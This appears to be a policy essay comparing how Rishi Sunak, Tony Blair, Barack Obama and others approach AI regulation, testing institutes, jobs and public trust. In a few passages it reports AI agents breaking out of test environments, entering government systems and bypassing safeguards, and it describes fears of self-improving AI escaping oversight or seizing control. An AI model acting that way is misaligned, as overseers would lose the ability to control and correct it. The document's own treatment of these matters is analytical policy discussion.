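On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He was relying on advice from the institute that Sunak founded. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned him about companies using AI to build their next models in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee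 and control it, though they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The warning exposes a limit of pre-release testing. Under Sunak's system, governments test a model just before its public release, which suits a model like Mythos, whose danger comes from what outsiders do with it. But a model that helps design its own successor can become dangerous inside the company, months before anyone plans to release it. Testers who wait for a release may come too late, and a company that keeps its strongest model for its own use might never call them in. Finding a danger also doesn't mean that governments know how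 to remove it. Sunak said in May that governments would identify new risks and then work out what to do about them, but the directors' letter suggests that work on responses is not keeping up with the risks.

Yet the warning is also good evidence that he was right to create the institute. Without the institute, Burnham would have had to rely much more on what the companies chose to tell him. Instead, government experts who had tested the models could brief him directly, and he published their letter.

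Burnham has kept some of Sunak's method. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but the Prime Minister's Office announced no legal duty to accept it. He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Sunak's plan for mutual recognition lacks agreed standards. Burnham conceded that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

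### His paid posts

Sunak remained a member of Parliament after leaving office and took several outside posts. He returned to the bank Goldman Sachs as a senior adviser in July 2025. His part-time roles as a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic became public that October. Both are paid, and he said the money would go to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife.

Former British ministers had to seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), an official watchdog. In ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post, the committee told him not to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he was also not to:

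- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
- advise the company on bids or contracts involving the government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

The committee also told him not to lobby the government for Microsoft, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK ex-PM Sunak lands roles at Microsoft, Anthropic*. It warned that the risks of his work for Goldman Sachs were hard to mitigate without knowing which clients he would advise, according to the left-wing site Left Foot Forward.

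ACOBA worried mainly that people could see Sunak's appointment at Anthropic as giving the company unfair access and influence, at a time of intense lobbying over how to regulate AI. It didn't think the job was a reward for anything he had done in office. Sunak answered that he would work as a kind of internal think tank, would not advise on British policy and would have no contact with the government. Anthropic confirmed that it would keep his role separate from lobbying.

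The two-year limits ran from his last day in office and expired in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and a separate parliamentary rule against paid lobbying applies while he is an MP. ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*, three days after it published its advice on the two technology posts.

Elliott described Sunak as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That is unfair in one respect, because he opposed new AI laws as prime minister, well before either company hired him. But his views suit his employers. A single test that many countries accept would save Microsoft and Anthropic time and money, and he set out the idea on a podcast presented by Microsoft's president. He acknowledged his interest when he praised Anthropic's willingness to discuss Mythos with the US administration, adding "I would say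 this, wouldn't I?"

### Jobs, and the risk of adopting AI too slowly

Sunak used to share the common view that AI, like earlier technologies, would create more jobs than it destroyed. He still hopes it will, but in 2026 he told Smith and Elliott that AI could plausibly be different, because it is spreading faster and affects more kinds of work at once. He pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the internet took seven years and the telephone about fifty.

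The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT for free, while a telephone needed wires to the house. Trying a chatbot is also very different from replacing an employee with one. His point about breadth is better. Workers who lost their jobs to a machine in the past could often move to an occupation the machine didn't affect, but AI may affect many office jobs at once.

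Sunak wants governments to encourage employers to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. Besides training, he suggests changing the tax system. Employers pay social security taxes on wages but not on an AI agent's work, which gives them a reason to choose the agent. He would cut these taxes and ideally abolish them. He accepts that governments would have to raise these very large sums elsewhere, but hasn't said where.

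Sunak told Elliott that he regretted not doing more in office to prepare the public for these changes. He said that a prime minister can push only a few personal priorities through the whole of government, and that AI should be one of three.

Even so, he thinks the bigger risk for Britain is adopting AI too slowly and falling behind other countries, an argument Blair also makes. His favourite precedent is the printing press. A German invented it, but Sunak says the Dutch gained most from it because they had less censorship, no restrictive guilds and better financial markets. Britain could likewise benefit from AI that other countries invent. His case for fast adoption is hard to reconcile with his fear that AI will displace workers too quickly.

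Sunak also worries that people in Western countries trust AI much less than people in India, China or Singapore do, and that voters' distrust will lead to it being banned, regulated or left unused. Independent testing should reassure people who fear an attack or an accident. But the complaints he told Smith he hears from the public are mostly about energy bills, lost jobs and a few companies making a great deal of money. Security tests can't resolve these social questions, which he wants to keep out of the safety agenda.

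## Tony Blair and Barack Obama: AI as an economic and political upheaval

Sunak wants to keep public complaints about lost jobs and a few companies' wealth out of the safety agenda, but these complaints are central for Tony Blair and Barack Obama. Both expect AI to transform work and government. Blair worries most about countries that are slow to use it, and Obama about who controls it and who gains.

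### Blair's case that no country can opt out

Blair (2026) published *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future* on 26 May 2026, when the party was arguing over whether to replace Keir Starmer as leader. He wrote that there is no point in debating whether the AI revolution is good or bad, because it is simply "the thing". He expects it to bring as much change as the two centuries since 1826, but much faster. He says AI will displace jobs and create new ones, and admits that nobody yet knows the full consequences.

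Blair's argument depends on his view that the United States and China, and eventually India, will be far ahead of every other country, leaving Britain a middle power. Such a country can't decide whether AI arrives, only how well it prepares, and he believes this preparation will determine whether countries rise or fall.

He therefore ends with a ten-point programme for Britain, and calls the ninth point, reorganising the whole of government around technology, the most important. He would bring in a new workforce with specialist technical skills rather than retrain the civil service, and let experienced people from outside Parliament run departments. Digital identity would be vital to the change. He would also put cheaper energy ahead of net zero, partly because AI needs so much electricity, and focus more on training workers whose jobs AI will affect.

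Blair devotes little of the essay to safety. He warns that someone sitting in their front room could soon hack into vital national infrastructure and bring it down, and he counts this among the revolution's "existential dangers". But none of his ten points is a measure against such an attack. In his one substantial passage on regulation, he complains that the European Union gives too much weight to the dangers, and he thinks Britain can't fully rejoin if that continues.

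Much of Blair's argument is right for a country like Britain. If British hospitals and tax offices refused to use AI, American and Chinese companies would go on building it and criminals would still use it against British targets, leaving Britain with most of the risk and little of the benefit. But several countries together may be able to limit a technology that none of them can stop alone. No single government could have ended atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop theirs. Blair's argument is therefore a good reason for Britain to prepare, but a weaker reason for the United States and China to treat the pace of AI as beyond their control.

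### The 2023 plan for a national laboratory

Three years earlier, Blair had put his name to a much more detailed plan for safety, *A New National Purpose*, which he published on 13 June 2023 with William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party. In their foreword, Blair and Hague (2023) called for a national laboratory to work on safe AI with companies and other countries. They also wanted Britain and its allies to push for a UN framework on urgent safeguards, and British regulation to follow American standards closely enough to attract start-ups.

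Four other people, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), wrote the report itself. They gave three reasons for not leaving safety to companies. Competition leads companies to give safety a lower priority, a company that controls advanced AI could become more powerful than the state, and a government can't regulate something it doesn't understand. One risk they listed was that AI smarter than humans could seize ultimate control in pursuit of its own objectives.

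They called the laboratory Sentinel and gave it three tasks:

- to examine the most capable models and find ways to control them, while working out how to regulate them;
- to advise governments on how close superintelligence was, and if necessary help coordinate a slowdown;
- to pay for research into kinds of AI that people can understand more easily, which companies might neglect because they earn less.

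Sentinel would keep some of its tests secret, because a model trained on the test questions might pass without being safe. Companies would at first pledge to hand over their code and other details, and governments could make this a legal duty if enough countries agreed. Governments could also refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel had not evaluated. The aim was for Sentinel to grow within five years into an international regulator comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model The Elders had chosen two weeks before.

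The plan was expensive. For comparison, the paper cited Google DeepMind's earlier budget of about £1 billion a year, and it said that funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter. It also called for users of large amounts of public computing power to show that they would use it responsibly, and for a law requiring companies to label deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI).

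In their foreword, Blair and Hague discuss the laboratory and the UN framework but don't mention a slowdown or a duty to hand over models. Those ideas come from the other authors, although both politicians put their names to the whole report.

Britain has since built part of Sentinel. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises ministers, but companies still decide whether to give it access. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of a power to stop a dangerous system, and of controls on models that companies use internally. The 2023 report had predicted the problem with access and suggested a way to deal with it.

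### From a possible slowdown to faster adoption

The institute's later proposals on safety were more cautious. In September 2024 it published recommendations, written with outside specialists, for a planned British AI law. It proposed keeping separate rules for each sector and making the AI Safety Institute independent, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of 'AI Bill'* (2024). Under sector rules, a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This works well for a diagnostic tool, but no regulator is obviously responsible for a frontier model that can do both hospital and bank work and also help a hacker.

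A January 2026 paper by government technology advisers dealt with sovereignty, meaning how far a country can make its own decisions about the AI it uses. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026) presents the paper as an argument for agency rather than self-sufficiency. The paper offered governments a framework called "Control, Steer, Depend" for finding and using their strengths. As the names suggest, a country would own some parts of its AI, influence others and rely on foreigners for the rest. The risk addressed here is dependence on another country rather than unsafe models.

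Blair's own contribution was a comment for the press, in which he said that countries that use AI widely and negotiate their place in the world with clarity and ambition "will not see their sovereignty eroded". This was a bold promise, and eight months later the dispute over who should be first to test new American models showed how much Britain still depended on Washington.

On 21 September 2026, the day The Elders published their principles, Blair warned leaders against giving in to a growing "techlash", a public backlash against technology. *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that his institute said governments should neither leave AI companies unchecked nor sharply curb AI development. The institute wanted a much bigger system of independent testing and a complete overhaul of government. Blair wrote that governments could not "protect themselves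 from AI by ignoring it", and that countries which had failed to absorb earlier technologies had suffered lasting harm.

The warning came at an awkward moment. A former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just accused developers of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed calls to pace development at the frontier. Blair's historical argument doesn't answer them, because it concerns countries that failed to use a technology. If companies stopped training stronger models, a British hospital could keep using the existing ones, and would probably need years to get full value from them. A government can adopt AI quickly and still support slower development at the frontier, and the 2023 paper left room for both.

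### The poll on public trust

The institute is interested in public opinion because it is interested in adoption, and people who distrust AI won't use it. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports a survey of 3,727 British adults, conducted with the polling company Ipsos between 30 May and 4 June 2025. According to the institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025), 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. The most common main barrier to using AI, named by 38%, was distrust of its answers.

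About half of the respondents had not used generative AI in the past year. Among those who had never used AI, 56% saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users. The institute concluded that experience builds trust. It recommended national training programmes, public lectures and open days at AI laboratories, and advised ministers to talk about daily life rather than computer chips. It also said that AI systems must be trustworthy, which would take thorough safety testing and proportionate regulation.

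The figures don't show that using AI makes people trust it. People who already distrust AI may avoid it, and the weekly users were more often young, male and well paid, so they may have had other reasons for optimism. Researchers could test this by giving a random group of non-users access and training, then comparing their views with those of non-users who received neither.

Some distrust is also well founded, and an open day won't do much to reduce it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed that AI won't spread through the economy without trust, but blamed the lack of trust on recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

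Jakob Mökander, director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute, said that people need proof that AI will "work for them, not happen to them". A year later, Blair's message was that AI is coming whatever anyone thinks of it, which is rather close to what Mökander wanted governments to avoid. By July 2026 the institute was also blaming low trust in government itself. Its *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) cites living costs and failing public services as reasons why citizens doubt that their governments can manage another upheaval.

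### Can a democracy shape the technology?

Wes Streeting, one of the Labour politicians Blair had discussed in his essay, replied in the Guardian the next day with *Blair wants to leave our future to the markets* (2026). He agreed that AI would change work, education and government as profoundly as steam power or electricity had, but disagreed about what should follow. The headline stated his belief that democracy can still improve people's lives, and he wanted Labour to have the confidence to shape the future.

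The think tank IPPR had made a similar case a month earlier in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026). IPPR accepts that AI will be transformative but argues that governments have the tools to shape it for the public's benefit, though time is running out. It also concedes that governments have struggled to explain what a good outcome would look like. Even a middle power can set conditions when it buys software, decide who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes and refuse permission for a data centre.

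Blair answered his critics in the Observer on 30 May with *The Future Demands a Radical Response* (Blair, 2026), which his institute republished. He wrote that accepting a change doesn't mean having no say in it, and that policy exists to provide that say. He argued that AI could make society fairer or create a new form of inequality, depending on who gets access to its benefits. He also said that the big American technology companies "need sensible regulation", but he didn't describe any. He expects people to use those companies' technology whether they like it or not, and sees Britain's opportunity in applying it.

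After this exchange, Blair's and Obama's positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Both think governments can decide how hospitals, schools and employers use AI. They disagree about how much a government should direct markets, and Blair shows little interest in influencing what companies build.

### Larry Ellison's money

Other critics think Blair's views suit his institute's largest donor, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the American software company Oracle. Oracle sells databases and computing power, including to governments, so it could profit if states reorganised themselves around AI. *Tony Blairosaurus* (2026), a post on the blog Tax Research UK, dismissed the claim of a new industrial revolution by remarking that Blair would say that, "given who funds him", and described his advice as surrender. Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece, called the institute a "shadow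 state" in his polemic *The anxious ghost of Tony Blair strikes again* (2026).

Varoufakis put Ellison's funding of the institute at £130 million. He may have confused pounds with dollars, since the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in 2025 that Ellison had given $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and pledged another $218 million. Either sum is very large relative to the institute's annual turnover.

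Blair denies that the money shaped his opinion. He wrote that he believes in the revolution "not because my Institute has been bought off by tech bros" but because he studies what is happening. His record gives him some support, since he pushed for national identity cards as prime minister, long before these gifts. But a donor can influence an institute without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which convictions to back with hundreds of staff and access to ministers. When the institute recommends large government purchases of technology, ministers have good reason to seek a second opinion from someone Oracle's co-founder doesn't fund.

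### Obama from 2023 to 2025

Obama has given his views on AI in interviews, talks and social media posts. In November 2023, shortly after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, Obama said on the podcast Decoder that governments should put guardrails around the risks they could foresee while leaving room for innovation.

By 2025, Obama was talking mostly about jobs. At Hamilton College in New York State that April, he said that the most advanced models could already write code better than most programmers, and that much routine programming work would disappear. He expected the same in other professions. At the end of May, he shared an article in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

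David Sacks, then President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, charged in 2025 that warnings like these served a push for global control of the technology. Even if that were some people's motive, it would have no bearing on whether office jobs are about to disappear. The charge also fits Obama poorly, because when he later called for regulation, he named the United States as the starting point. He did encourage people working on AI to cooperate across borders, but Sacks's complaint applies better to The Elders, who openly want binding international rules.

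### Obama's public regulatory structure

In 2026 Obama answered questions from two members of his foundation's leadership programmes. Oyungoo Enkhbold, who runs a free online platform that teaches people in Mongolia and Central Asia about AI, asked how democratic leaders could use AI's benefits without turning it against their own citizens. According to the Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, he told her that AI would be even more disruptive than social media. He expected faster cancer research, smarter electricity grids and perhaps a personal tutor for a child in a remote village, but he didn't think any of this would happen responsibly without guardrails.

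Obama's main argument is that governments had some influence over earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, because they helped fund them from the start. AI is very expensive to develop, and private companies control it. He concludes that the public needs another way to influence it, "some public regulatory structure that helps to steer where this technology goes". He wants this structure to prevent harm such as misinformation and deepfakes, and to push companies towards things people need, so that the gains don't go only to "a few wealthy corporations".

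This is a good explanation of why AI needs more deliberate oversight than the early internet did, but it is much less clear what the oversight would consist of. Obama hasn't said whether he wants a new agency, what powers it would have, or whether it could keep a model off the market. A body can prevent harm by testing and banning models, but a government that wants companies to work on cancer research or rural schools usually has to pay for that work.

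A week later he spoke to a group of European leaders and told Jenny Romano, who runs a technology company in Portugal, that he had not yet seen an effective regulatory framework. He suggested that people working on AI unite around a short list of issues: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarking.

Each would need a different policy. Governments can offer displaced workers training or income support, or change how they tax labour. Safeguards for agents are partly technical, such as limiting which systems an agent can enter and requiring a person's approval before it spends money or deletes files. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environments in July 2026 show why these safeguards are needed.

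Watermarking helps people identify AI-generated text, images and sound by hiding a signal in them that software can detect. It works only if the model's maker cooperates. A forger can use a model without a watermark or try to remove the signal, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a video is real. News organisations can also attach a verifiable record of origin to genuine recordings.

Obama kept the list short because he wants ordinary people to take part. He said that they already suspect AI will threaten their jobs, worsen social media and change how their children learn, but "nobody's structuring the conversation in a trustworthy way". He also warned that experts lose support when they sound condescending. Because he chose familiar worries, the list omits biological weapons and superintelligence, though safeguards for agents would help with some forms of loss of control.

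### Steering AI or rebuilding the state around it

Both men want to educate the public about AI, but for different purposes. Blair's institute hopes that people who understand AI will use it more. Obama wants them to be able to question people in power and hold them to account. A training course designed for Blair's purpose might teach a nurse to write notes with AI, while one designed for Obama's would also teach her to ask who checked the system and what happens to her patients' data.

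Blair thinks the state is too slow and badly organised to make use of AI, so he wants to reform it. Obama thinks private companies have too much control over AI's direction and wants the state to change what they do. This difference comes partly from where they governed, since the United States has legal authority over most of the leading companies, while Britain has to deal with them largely as a customer.

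A government could try to do both, but Blair's project can make Obama's harder. Once a tax office or health service can't function without a company's models, a minister will hesitate to fine that company or suspend its product. Governments could reduce the danger by keeping the ability to switch suppliers and passing the rules before they sign the largest contracts.

### Other former leaders

Mario Draghi, the former prime minister of Italy, shares Blair's worry about European regulation but has made a more specific request. In Brussels on 16 September 2025, he said the EU should pause the next stage of its AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, until it better understood the drawbacks. Two months later, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules.

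In the Washington Post in June 2023, Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, offered the Christchurch Call as a model for governing AI. She and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched it after a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers at a mosque in 2019. It brings governments, technology companies and civil society groups together to keep terrorist material off the internet. Such an arrangement is quicker to set up than a treaty, but companies join by choice and face no penalty if they break their commitments.
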